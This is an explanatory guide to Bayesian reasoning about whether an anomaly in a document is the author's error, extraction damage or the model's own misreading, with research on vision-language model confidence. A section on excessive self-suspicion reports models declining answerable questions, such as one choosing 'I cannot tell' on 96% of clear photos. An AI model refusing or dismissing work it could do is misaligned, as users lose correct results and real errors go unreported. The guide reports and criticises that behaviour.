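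where S is the sum of P(cause) × P(oddity | cause) over all four causes, so that the results add up to 100%.

P(cause) is the base rate, or how often this cause produces an error of any kind in a passage like this one. P(oddity | cause) is the fit, or how likely an error from this cause is to take this form. A rare cause can therefore be more probable than a common one if it fits much better.

### A missing root sign

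Suppose a model is reviewing a paper whose extracted text gives the error of an estimate as proportional to 1/n, where n is the sample size. The model expected 1/√n. In the case Bianchi and colleagues described, extraction had dropped the square root sign, but here the cause is unknown.

The author may have forgotten the root, the extraction software may have dropped it, or the model may have overlooked it in the text. Or 1/n may be correct, since some estimates do improve that fast. One example is using the largest value in a sample to estimate the upper limit of a uniform distribution. All the base rates and fits in this example are invented:

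| Cause | Base rate | Fit to a missing root | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's error | 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 9% |
| Extraction | 1% | 0.4 | 0.0040 | 70% |
| Misreading | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 4% |
| Mistaken expectation | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.0010 | 18% |

The probabilities add up to 101% because of rounding. Extraction is by far the most likely cause because it damages formulas twice as often as authors do, and it often does so by losing a small mark. The model's self-suspicion, the probability it gives to an error in its pipeline or its own reading, is 74%.

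The model then looks at the page image, which also seems to show 1/n. If the author left out the root, or if 1/n is correct, the printed page has no root, and the model will see none with probability 0.98. If extraction or a misreading caused the error, the page has a root, and the probability that the model also misses it in the image is 0.05.

Next, the model finds that the paper's own proof arrives at √n. This is very unlikely if 1/n is correct (0.05). It is likely if the root vanished somewhere between the page and the model (0.9), and a little less likely if the author made the mistake (0.7), because the author might have repeated it in the proof. Multiplying each product by the new fits gives:

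| Cause | Text alone | Fit to an image without a root | After the image | Fit to a proof with √n | After the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's error | 9% | 0.98 | 29% | 0.7 | 59% |
| Extraction | 70% | 0.05 | 12% | 0.9 | 31% |
| Misreading | 4% | 0.05 | 1% | 0.9 | 2% |
| Mistaken expectation | 18% | 0.98 | 58% | 0.05 | 8% |

Given the image, the most likely explanation is that the model's expectation is wrong. If the model blamed the author at that point, it would be wrong about seven times in ten. The proof then nearly rules out a mistaken expectation. The probability of an extraction error goes back up from 12% to 31%, even though the proof contains no information about the software, because the probability taken from the mistaken expectation is divided among the remaining causes.

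The image could also have settled the question. Given these numbers, it had about a 70% chance of showing a root, which would have lowered the probability of an author's error to 0.2% and raised the probability of an extraction error to 95%.

The calculation assumes that exactly one of the four causes is at work. It also assumes, often wrongly, that the image and the proof are independent pieces of evidence once we know the cause.

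### Evidence that repeats itself

Suppose the model had reread the extracted text instead of looking at the image. If the cause were an extraction error, an author's error or a mistaken expectation, the text would still have no root on the second reading, so each has a fit of 0.98. Only a misreading becomes less likely, but the model may make the same mistake twice, so suppose its fit is 0.3. The probability of an extraction error then rises from 70% to 72%, and that of an author's error stays at 9%. If the model treated the second reading as if it had looked at the image, it would wrongly lower the probability of an extraction error to 12%.

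The image isn't fully independent evidence either. A model that has just read 1/n in the text may be more likely to see 1/n in the image. If it would miss a printed root 30% of the time instead of 5%, extraction remains the most likely cause even after the model checks the image, at 44%. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related effect. When two outside sources are wrong equally often, the one whose errors resemble the model's own does more harm, because the model adopts those errors more readily.

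Asking the same model many times has a similar weakness. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers per question from models on difficult science and mathematics tests. In one set of results from the science test, the models largely agreed with themselves on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

Different models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much information as

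n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 judges. The formula describes the uncertainty of an average and doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

Using models from different companies may not help much. In the same study, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as strongly correlated (0.42) as those of Google's Gemini models with each other (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more shared errors among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models in general. Hossain and colleagues found the lowest correlation, 0.07, between leading models and smaller open-weight ones.

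In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Agreement between readings is better evidence that they are correct when there are many ways to be wrong. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, but a reader can misread a ten-character product code in an enormous number of ways. *Consensus Entropy* (2025) uses agreement to check OCR without a correct transcript, assuming that correct readings will be similar and wrong ones will differ from each other.

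In a study of OCR for Manchu, *Combining Synthetic and Real Data for Low-Resource Historical OCR* (2026), three recognisers made 28, 32 and 34 errors on 753 words. All three gave the same wrong reading for only six of the 73 words that at least one of them misread. They therefore agreed on 686 words and were wrong on 0.9% of those, compared with 3.7% of all words for the best recogniser alone. Even so, their errors were far from independent. If they had been independent, the expected number of words misread by all three would have been only about 0.05 (28 × 32 × 34 / 753²), even counting words they misread in different ways.

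The strength of the evidence from two matching readings also depends on what they agree on. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), which is about evidence in court, considers two independent witnesses who tell the same unusual story. Either might be lying, but two liars would be unlikely to invent the same odd details, so each makes the other more credible. Similarly, if two different programs both read "prbolem", their agreement is good evidence that the page has this typo. If two vision-language models both read "problem", their agreement is weaker evidence that the page has no typo, because both may have corrected one.

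### When to accuse and when to ask

Whether a 59% chance of an author's error justifies reporting one depends on what a report would achieve. Let B be the benefit of a correct report, C the cost of a false one, and p the probability that the author made the error. Reporting is better than silence on average if

pB − (1 − p)C > 0, or p > C / (B + C).

If a false accusation does four times as much harm as a correct report does good, the threshold for reporting an error is 4/5, or 80%. A model that is only 59% sure the formula is wrong should not tell the author that it is. Accusations of misconduct need a higher threshold. If a false one does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should be more than 99% sure before making it.

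*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same threshold for test questions. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. It would gain one point for a correct answer, get none for "I don't know", and lose t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A threshold of 0.8 therefore gives a penalty of 4. The paper also pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, although its formula gives 3. That looks like an error in the paper, but a reader who had only a transcript would also have to consider a misread digit.

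Stating a threshold doesn't guarantee that a model will meet it. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, derived the same rule and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow a target given in the prompt. When the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target.

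A reviewer can also ask the author a question, which changes the calculation. Suppose that asking "Should this be 1/√n?" brings 80% of the benefit of a direct report if the author did make an error, because the author may ignore the question. If the author made no error, suppose it costs a fifth of B for the time it takes to answer. Asking is then better than silence once p exceeds 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 20%. An accusation is better than a question only if its extra benefit outweighs its extra cost:

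p × 0.2B > (1 − p) × 3.8B, or p > 95%.

The 80% threshold applies only when the reviewer must either accuse or say nothing. If the reviewer can also ask a question, an accusation needs much stronger evidence, and at a probability of 59%, asking is clearly the better choice.

Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient, doing nothing and ordering a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the upper one, and test first in between. The comparison suggests that a second look at a document, which takes time, is worthwhile only if it could move the probability past a threshold. For the missing root, a sharper image of the formula could do that. If the image also showed no root, and the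 fits for extraction and misreading were 0.1, the probability of an author's error would rise from 59% to 83%, which passes the 80% threshold but not the 95% one.

### Reading as repair

Psychologists had used the same reasoning to explain how people understand imperfect language. *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation* (Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi, 2013) tested how people interpret sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Many readers take it to mean that the daughter received the candle, as if the word "to" had dropped out. The theory, called noisy-channel reading, treats the words as a signal that may have been distorted on the way. In this theory, the reader weighs how plausible each possible meaning is against how easily a sentence with that meaning could have been changed into the one on the page.

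Dizikes reported in *Decoding ‘noisy’ language in daily life* that people took a sentence literally about half the time if one edit would make it sensible, but about 97% of the time if it needed two. They were also more likely to assume that a word was missing than that an extra one had been added. This makes statistical sense because a deletion removes one of the few words in the sentence, while an insertion draws from the whole vocabulary, so any particular insertion is much less likely. By the same argument, when software copies characters, a missing root sign is more likely than an extra one to be extraction damage.

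Gibson and colleagues also found that readers made more repairs when they thought the text contained more errors, and fewer when strange meanings were more common. A document reviewer should likewise expect more extraction damage on a page that already has several garbled words, and should consider the next surprise more likely to be deliberate if the document has clearly stated an unusual convention several times.

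The kind of error matters as well as the number. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) describes an experiment by Ryskin and colleagues in which people corrected transcripts of speech. Those who had seen sentences with swapped words, such as "rescued by the fireman in the time of nick", were more likely to correct "the oven cleaned the grandmother" by swapping the nouns. Likewise, a model that has seen a parser drop superscripts should suspect that it turned 10⁶ into 106.

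Some versions of the theory count edits. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) assumes that the chance of a distortion falls exponentially with the number of edits. This assumption helps predict how acceptable people find certain nonsensical comparisons. But it would be a poor model of a document pipeline, where hundreds of edits can have a single cause, such as a faulty ligature rule that damages hundreds of words in the same way.

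The theory can also distinguish between an author's error and a reader's. Levy (2023), in *Noisy-channel sentence comprehension theory*, writes m for the intended message, u for the words the speaker produced and I for what reached the reader. This gives

P(m | I) ∝ P(m) × Σ P(u | m) × P(I | u),

where the sum runs over all the word sequences u that the speaker might have produced. P(u | m) covers the author's slips, and P(I | u) covers extraction and misreading. A mistaken expectation is a poor estimate of P(m).

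The reading experiments mostly don't show whether people blame the source or their own reading. Fang (2023), in *Alternative theories to (and evidence for) Gibson et al. (2013)'s Noisy-Channel Inference*, points out that Levy's original theory attributed the noise to the reader's perception, while Gibson and colleagues assumed that readers see the sentence correctly and attribute the fault to its producer. Fang objects that reading is unreliable, so some apparent repairs may be misreadings. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* also describes the source of these interpretations as controversial. A person who understands that the daughter got the candle may have noticed the missing "to" and supplied it, or may never have noticed that it was missing.

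This hardly matters for ordinary reading, where the aim is to recover the meaning, but a document checker needs to know about the error. In the handwriting experiments, the models that turned a false equation into a true one may have recovered what the writer should have written, but they removed the mistake a checker would need to report. Extra tasks may make this worse. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) gave models arithmetic to do while they answered questions about sentences. When the correct answer was "yes", the arithmetic widened the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences for every model. A model with many other checks to do could therefore be more likely to read a plausible version of the text instead of what is written.

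### One source or two

Two conflicting clues may not be about the same thing. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, studied this problem with flashes and tones. Nineteen people saw a flash, heard a tone, or both, each at one of five positions, and reported where each had come from. If both come from one place, the flash helps to locate the tone, because people locate sights more precisely than sounds. If they come from different places, the flash only misleads. For a flash that seems to be at position v and a tone that seems to be at position a, the probability of a single source is

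P(one | v, a) = P(v, a | one) × c / [P(v, a | one) × c + P(v, a | two) × (1 − c)],

where c is the probability of a single source before the person sees or hears anything.

A model based on this rule explained 97% of the variation in people's responses, while one that always combined the two signals explained 56%. The best-fitting value of c was only 0.28. A later review, *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, reports that people shift gradually from combining the signals to separating them as the signals get farther apart.

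When two numbers in a document disagree, a reviewer should ask whether they measure the same quantity before asking which is wrong. For example, the two counts of suggestions in the draft of the FIND paper seemed to conflict only because one included errors that the other left out. Similarly, a word in the text layer and a word in the page image are worth comparing only if they come from the same place on the page, which isn't certain if the parser has merged columns.

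The comparison doesn't hold for the size of a disagreement. A flash and a tone that are far apart probably have different sources, because people rarely make large errors in locating them. In text, one lost decimal point can change a number by a factor of 100. The parser that misread one digit of the total on a bill of lading changed it by only 1.4%, but the two figures still can't both be correct. A reviewer also can't compromise between 1/n and 1/√n the way a listener can settle on a position between the flash and the tone.

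### The harder reading

Scholars who edit ancient texts often choose between manuscripts that disagree. A traditional rule is to prefer the harder reading, the stranger or less familiar wording, because copyists were more likely to simplify a difficult phrase than to complicate an easy one. The mathematician G. H. Hardy explained the logic in 1940, in a passage reprinted on a page of quotations about *textual criticism*. If the Archbishop of Canterbury tells one person that he believes in God and another that he doesn't, the denial is probably true. He has many reasons to profess belief whether or not he believes, but hardly any reason to deny it falsely.

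This is again Bayes' rule. If one transcript has "prbolem" and the other "problem", the odds that the page has the typo are

[P(typo on page) × P(second reader corrects it)] / [P(no typo on page) × P(first reader introduces it)].

Suppose that one printed "problem" in 1,000 has this typo, that the second reader corrects it 5% of the time, and that the first reader turns a clean "problem" into exactly "prbolem" once in a million times. The odds are then about 50 to 1 in favour of the typo. (These numbers are invented too.)

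The handwriting experiments showed that vision-language models smooth the text, much as some copyists do. So if a vision-language model gives the easy reading and a traditional OCR program gives the hard one, the rule often favours the OCR program's reading.

It fails when a mechanical error explains the strange reading. Suppose the OCR program reads "rnodern" and the vision-language model reads "modern". Because "rn" looks like "m", the OCR program might make this mistake once in 1,000 times, while an author might type "rnodern" once in a million. If the vision-language model again has a 5% chance of correcting the source, the odds are about 20,000 to 1 in favour of the easier reading. According to Gardella and colleagues, traditional OCR programs typically make such visual errors. Human copyists made them too, and they also smoothed the text. *Logion* (2023), which describes a machine-learning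 tool for finding errors in Greek texts, lists simplified expressions alongside omissions and confusions between words of similar shape.

The rule can't settle the case of the root sign either. If the text layer has 1/n and a vision-language model reads 1/√n in the image, the model may have added the root because 1/√n is a familiar expression, or the extraction software may have dropped a root that is on the page. Even when the rule correctly identifies what is on the page, the author may have made a mistake, such as typing "prbolem".

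### When the base rates are unknown

All of these methods depend on knowing how often each kind of error occurs, which we rarely know. Even from the published results of the GPT-5 checker, we can tell almost nothing about what share of the false alarms OCR caused.

The poet and classical scholar A. E. Housman had a more basic objection to statistical rules for finding errors. In *The Application of Thought to Textual Criticism*, a lecture published in 1922, he compared the textual critic to a dog hunting for fleas. A dog that relied on statistics of area and population would catch a flea only by accident, because fleas have to be treated as individuals.

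Housman was right that the details of a case can matter more than general rates, but we can account for those details with Bayes' rule. In the root sign example, the base rates favoured an extraction error over an author's error by only 2 to 1, while the page image favoured an author's error by almost 20 to 1. A reviewer who has looked at the page would therefore reach the same conclusion even if the base rates were quite far off.

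We can test this by changing the rates. If extraction errors are three times as common as assumed, the final probability of an author's error drops from 59% to 36%. If they are a third as common, it rises to 74%. If authors make three times as many errors as assumed, it rises to 81%. With thresholds of 20% and 95%, the reviewer should ask a question in all of these cases. A reviewer who could only accuse or stay silent would have to accuse at 81%, so being able to ask also makes the decision less sensitive to bad estimates.

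The fits and the penalties for mistakes are also guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls it impractical to base penalties on real-world harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The exact percentages therefore deserve little trust. The calculation is more useful for showing which assumption the conclusion depends on, such as whether the model could have missed a root in the image.

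People can measure some of the rates by checking a sample by hand. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate judges are and which mistakes they share. A company could do the same for its pipeline by comparing extracted formulas with the printed pages. But if it checked 300 formulas and found three damaged, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%. The result would also apply only to similar documents, since clean exports and phone photographs are damaged in very different ways.

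Measuring how often authors made errors requires an expert who can tell their errors from copying errors. *An Annotated Dataset of Errors in Premodern Greek* (2024) shows the work involved. A model flagged one short word in a text by the Byzantine writer Michael Psellos, and an expert confirmed that it was a copyist's error. The expert's evidence included Psellos's usual grammar and the layout of the manuscript, where the same sentence had a related error that the model had missed, directly above the flagged word.

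## How well models know when they have misread

The missing root sign example assumed a fixed 0.2% chance that the model had misread the formula. But models misread faint photocopies more often than clean exports, so a model should be less confident in its reading of a faint photocopy. If it is, its confidence can help identify which readings to recheck. However, this only helps catch misreadings. If the extraction software dropped the root sign, the model can be correctly certain that the text it received contains 1/n.

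### Scoring confidence

Suppose two models each read ten invoice totals, and each gets eight right. Model A gives every reading a confidence of 80%. Model B gives 90% to its eight correct readings and 60% to its two wrong ones. Three common measures give these results:

| Measure | Perfect score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
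| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

To find the expected calibration error (ECE), we sort the answers into groups of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

For model B, this is 0.8 × |1 − 0.9| + 0.2 × |0 − 0.6| = 0.20. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

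Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which two totals to recheck. Rechecking every reading below 75% confidence would catch both of model B's errors. But B's figures would distort a Bayes' rule calculation, because it assigns 60% confidence to readings that are always wrong. A good AUROC is enough for choosing what to recheck, but weighing the causes of an error also requires good calibration.

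### Stated, internal and advance confidence

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in a reading is to ask it. The answer, such as "90%", is the model's stated confidence.

A model's internal confidence comes from the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token at each step. Software can average the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. If a model reads a total as the three tokens "7", "," and "010", with probabilities of 0.99, 1.00 and 0.56, the average is 0.85. In a transcript of 100 tokens where the other 99 each had a probability of 0.99, the same doubtful token would lower the average only from 0.99 to 0.986. A document checker should therefore look at the probability of the number in question rather than the average for the page.

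Internal confidence has two other drawbacks. The software around the model has to collect the probabilities, and some companies don't provide them. Confidence may also be high when a model rewrites text, because the model replaces a typo with the word it expected. The studies below don't separate rewriting from other errors, so they don't show how often this happens.

Advance confidence is a forecast a model makes before it sees the document, such as "I will read 95% of the totals on photographed receipts correctly". A reliable forecast would let a system ask for a sharper scan or choose a different reader before starting.

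Stated and internal confidence can differ greatly, and calibration error can hide the difference. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small VLM, on photographs of food. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011, better than the 0.053 for its internal confidence. But its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.56, compared with 0.95 for its internal confidence. Like model A, the model gave nearly the same figure every time, and that figure happened to be close to its overall accuracy.

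### What models expect to find hard

*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) compares all three kinds of confidence. The researchers tested 27 open-weight VLMs with 2 to 31 billion parameters and six proprietary models on 12,855 questions from existing benchmarks. The questions covered 13 kinds of task, including reading text, counting objects and judging distances. Before answering any of them, each model saw a description and two examples of each kind of task, then forecast its accuracy on 100 new examples of that kind. The researchers scored these forecasts for 11 of the 13 kinds.

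Of the 26 open-weight models that reliably gave a usable forecast, 23 overestimated their accuracy. On average, the 26 forecast 84% and achieved 72%. Two of the strongest proprietary models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, underestimated their accuracy by 18 and 12 points respectively. GPT-6.1 Terra forecast 86% on average and achieved 87%, but its lowest forecast was for finding small details in large images, where it scored 94%.

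Kim and Moon also used the forecasts to predict which of two kinds of task a model would find harder, comparing seven kinds in all. The open-weight models' forecasts were right for 52% of pairs, with more weight on pairs that differed more in accuracy, while the average accuracy of the other models was right for 94%. Changing the examples in the prompt raised the 52% to between 58% and 68%, still far below 94%. A model's forecasts for "a typical vision-language model" predicted its own difficulties slightly better than its forecasts for itself did. Published results for other models are therefore a better guide to what a model is likely to misread than the model's own answers.

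Most of the variation in accuracy came from task difficulty (44%) and the model's general ability (36%). The remaining 20% came from each model's particular strengths and weaknesses. To isolate these, Kim and Moon fitted a line that predicted a model's accuracy on each kind of task from the other models' average. They fitted a second line to its forecasts in the same way, then correlated the distances from the two lines.

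GLM-4.6V-Flash, for example, was 6 points above its accuracy line for reading text and 8 points above it for finding small details. Its forecast was 13 points above the forecast line for reading text, which fits, but 4 points below it for small details. Over all 11 kinds, the correlation was 0.33. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts followed the model's particular strengths perfectly, and 0 that they didn't follow them at all. The results were:

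| Kind of confidence | Open-weight models (average) | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before answering | 0.12 | −0.03 | −0.45 |
| Internal, from five questions of each kind | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Internal, from all questions | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

Stated confidence after each answer did little better than the forecasts, with an average correlation of 0.13. The models' token probabilities therefore contain some information about their weaknesses that the models don't express in words. The researchers got this information just by averaging the probabilities, without needing to know which answers were right.

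The signal is weak, however. With five questions of each kind, it beat the forecasts in only 17 of the 26 open-weight models. The figures for the two GPT models are each based on only 11 kinds of task. Kim and Moon also used internal confidence to decide which kinds of question a model should hand to a stronger system. On a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is the best possible, internal confidence scored 0.11 with five questions of each kind, while the other models' average accuracy scored 0.84.

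Models also misjudged how much accuracy they would lose on blurred or crowded images. Of 25 open-weight models, 23 expected blur to lower their accuracy more than it did, and they often forecast a score near zero. Part of this overestimate comes from the test's multiple-choice format, because a model that can't see the image will still guess some answers correctly. With crowded images, all the models underestimated the loss, and 22 of 27 forecast nearly the same accuracy for counting 21 to 50 objects as for counting one to three.

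When the prompt included 15 of the model's earlier answers to each kind of question, marked right or wrong, the average error of its forecasts fell from 22 to 12 points. Without the marks, it fell only to 19. Using the share of those 15 answers that were right as the forecast gave an error of 9 points, so a company that has checked a sample by hand would do better to use the measured accuracy than to ask the model to forecast from the sample.

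### When the image gets worse

In an earlier study, *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), Ferdous tested whether models' confidence falls when an image becomes harder to read. Two small models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, identified the dish in each of 100 photographs by choosing from four options. Ferdous then repeated the test with six kinds of damage common in phone photographs, such as blur, glare and low light, each at three levels of severity.

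Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. Its internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did. Internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 with the strongest motion blur and 0.95 with the lowest resolution, compared with 0.57 and 0.50 for stated confidence. The model made seven or eight mistakes in each of these conditions. Ferdous also counts the results on clean images as clear evidence of a difference, but the model made only one mistake on them, so the AUROC there depends entirely on where that mistake ranked by confidence.

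Neither kind of confidence was a reliable guide to accuracy in very low light. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while its stated confidence fell by only 3 points and its internal confidence by 6. The AUROC of its internal confidence dropped to 0.62, which is not clearly better than chance. SmolVLM had the same problem, and Ferdous could hardly get it to state a confidence.

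Correcting the confidence scores afterwards did not help in very low light. An adjustment fitted on clean images reduced the calibration error on those images from 0.090 to 0.002, but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in very low light. The exact light level at which the model fails is uncertain. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, the same version of Qwen2-VL still scored 60% at this light level, perhaps because the prompt or scoring was different.

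Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, found a similar failure in simulated fog. Five small VLMs had to identify an object inside a red box in up to 1,000 photographs, again from four options. When visibility was about two metres, accuracy was close to chance, but four of the models still averaged 68% to 84% internal confidence. Replacing the photograph with a plain grey rectangle gave almost the same figures.

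Internal confidence was a good guide in lighter fog but little better than chance in thick fog. For Qwen3-VL-2B, its AUROC was 0.98 when visibility was about 60 metres, 0.89 at 16 metres and 0.53 at two metres. If models behave the same way with documents, internal confidence could pick out a few misread words on a mostly legible page, but it would not reveal that a whole page is illegible.

The models did much better when they could choose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". With visibility of about eight metres, the same four models were right 31% to 41% of the time without this option, and chose it 85% to 97% of the time when they had it. How often they chose it depended heavily on its wording and the type of question. When the option was "I don't know" instead, Qwen3-VL-2B chose it only 53% of the time. When the models were asked whether the box contained a particular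 object and could answer "yes", "no" or "I cannot tell", none of the four chose "I cannot tell" more than 10% of the time.

### Misread text

Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tested confidence on questions about text in documents, charts, photographs and videos. They compared several ways of deciding when Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma3-12B should withhold an answer. A decision counted as correct if it kept a right answer or withheld a wrong one:

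| Basis for withholding an answer | Correct decisions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Correct decisions, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to answer "I don't know" | 43% | 50% |
| The model's own rating from 1 to 5 | 60% | 46% |
| Average token probability | 67% | 66% |
| Agreement with five further answers | 65% | 71% |
| Classifiers trained on the model's internal activity | 75% | 73% |

Permission to answer "I don't know" had little effect because the models rarely used it. The option may have worked better in the fog experiment because it was one of the listed answers.

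The classifiers in the last row are small programs that learn to predict errors from the calculations inside the model. On three of the four sets of questions, they worked best with the model's middle layers, which suggests that the model loses some information about errors before the output. But they need training examples similar to the questions they are used on. When the researchers trained Qwen's classifiers on charts, maps and web pages and tested them on the other sets, their share of correct decisions fell to 54%, compared with 68% for agreement between answers.

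### Larger and newer models

Results from small models only partly apply to larger ones. When Ferdous compared versions of Qwen2-VL with 2 and 7 billion parameters, the AUROC of internal confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.98, while that of stated confidence rose only from 0.61 to 0.69. The larger model's internal confidence was also safer for deciding when to answer. With a threshold set so that it answered 90% of the clean images, the larger model answered only 39% of those in very low light and got all of those answers right. With the same kind of threshold, the smaller model still gave wrong answers to 12% of the images with strong glare.

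But the fog experiment had the opposite result for Qwen3-VL-4B, the larger of the two Qwen models tested. In the thickest fog, its average stated confidence fell to 61%, while its internal confidence stayed at 84%. So size alone doesn't determine which kind of confidence is the better guide.

Older commercial models were overconfident too. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images with added noise, blur and compression. Asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4V correctly named an ear tag, with 95% confidence. With some noise added to the picture, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

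In general, the models' accuracy fell faster than their confidence as the damage increased, so their calibration error rose. Refusing to answer could improve calibration, partly because the study excluded refusals from the calculation. The study was small, with 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) also found that VLMs were poorly calibrated, though models that use images in their reasoning did noticeably better.

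Not all the newer proprietary models that Kim and Moon tested share this overconfidence. Two of the strongest underestimated their own performance. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also forecast the effect of image damage much better than the open-weight models did. These tests probably understate what current models can do, because Kim and Moon turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level available. When they turned it on for two open-weight models, the average error in forecasts for crowded or low-resolution images fell from 32 to 9 points for Qwen3.8-27B and from 37 to 29 for Gemma-4-31B.

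Tests of leading models on hard-to-read text tend to measure accuracy rather than confidence. *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) compared 20 VLMs available online, including GPT-6 Astra, on phone videos of packaging, books and other objects. The models began to make more mistakes when the letters were less than about 20 pixels high, although most could read clean computer-generated text down to about five pixels. Software could therefore measure letter height and warn the model when the letters are too small, without relying on the model's confidence.

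In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 declined to transcribe five of 2,465 images because the handwriting was too hard to read. The researchers found that all five would be unusually difficult even for a fluent reader of Urdu, so the refusals were well placed. However, they don't show how many other illegible images the model guessed at.

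### Too much self-suspicion

A model can also doubt readings that are correct. *Exploring In-Context Learning for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2026) reports that models sometimes explained at length why an image was too difficult to transcribe, even when it showed readable letters that didn't form a real word. With different examples in the prompt, they could sometimes transcribe the same image. A document checker that did the same might see "prbolem", conclude that it had misread the word, and fail to report the typo.

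SmolVLM2-2.2B, one of the models in the fog experiment, chose "I cannot tell" for 96% of the clear photographs. Without that option, it identified the object correctly in 85% of them. So for at least 81% of the photographs, it declined to answer a question it could have got right.

In document checking, this kind of doubt can hide real errors. Suppose 1% of contracts contain a wrong total, and the model misreads a correct total in 0.1% of them. If these are the only possible causes of a mismatch, about 91% of mismatches are the author's errors (1 / 1.1). A model that overestimates its misreading rate at 5% would put the probability of an author's error at only 17% (1 / 6), which is below the 20% at which asking the author became worthwhile in the earlier example. The model would then not raise a mismatch that is very probably a real error.

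The model could check the page again, but checking everything takes a lot of work. With a misreading rate of 0.1%, a model that doubted all of its readings would check 1,000 totals to find one mistake. If it instead attached a warning to every finding, the client couldn't tell which ones were really doubtful. Instructions meant to make a model more careful may also make it less accurate. One model that Lee and colleagues told not to correct anything made more errors on clean pages.

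No published study appears to have counted how often models notice a real error in a document and dismiss it as extraction damage. The nearest evidence is about models that decline to answer or transcribe, which is a different mistake. Yao and colleagues' score penalises needless withholding by giving one point for a right answer, zero for a withheld one and minus one for a wrong one. But a model could do well on that score and still blame extraction for an author's error that it had read correctly. So when a checker makes few false accusations, we can't tell whether it judges errors well or dismisses too many real ones.

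## Checking again and reporting what was found

A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it has misread something, so it often has to look again. Some checks take a second, while others need a new tool or the client's help. The table lists seven, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | Cause it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the passage | A slip in reading or arithmetic | Anything that changed before the text reached the model |
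| Look for the same item elsewhere in the document | A mistaken expectation | Which of two conflicting statements is wrong |
| Compare the text with the page image | Damage to the extracted text | Whether the author made a mistake on the page |
| Enlarge the image | A misreading of small characters | Detail that the scan never captured |
| Extract the text with a different kind of tool | A fault peculiar to the first tool | Faults that both tools share |
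| Obtain the original file | Damage from export, scanning or extraction | Whether the author meant what the file contains |
| Ask the user | Anything the user knows or can see on paper | What only the author knows |

The order of the checks isn't fixed. Asking a client who has the signed contract at hand can be faster than having a developer install a second OCR program. A model should skip any check that can't test the cause it suspects, and stop checking when further results are unlikely to change its report.

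The three items in the contract add up to €7,010, but the stated total is €7,910. The model can start by adding up the items again and writing out the total digit by digit. If it is reading an image, it should read the digits before doing the sum, because the handwriting experiments showed that models change digits to make the arithmetic work. A second reading that matches the first is weak evidence that the reading is correct, since the same model may repeat its mistake.

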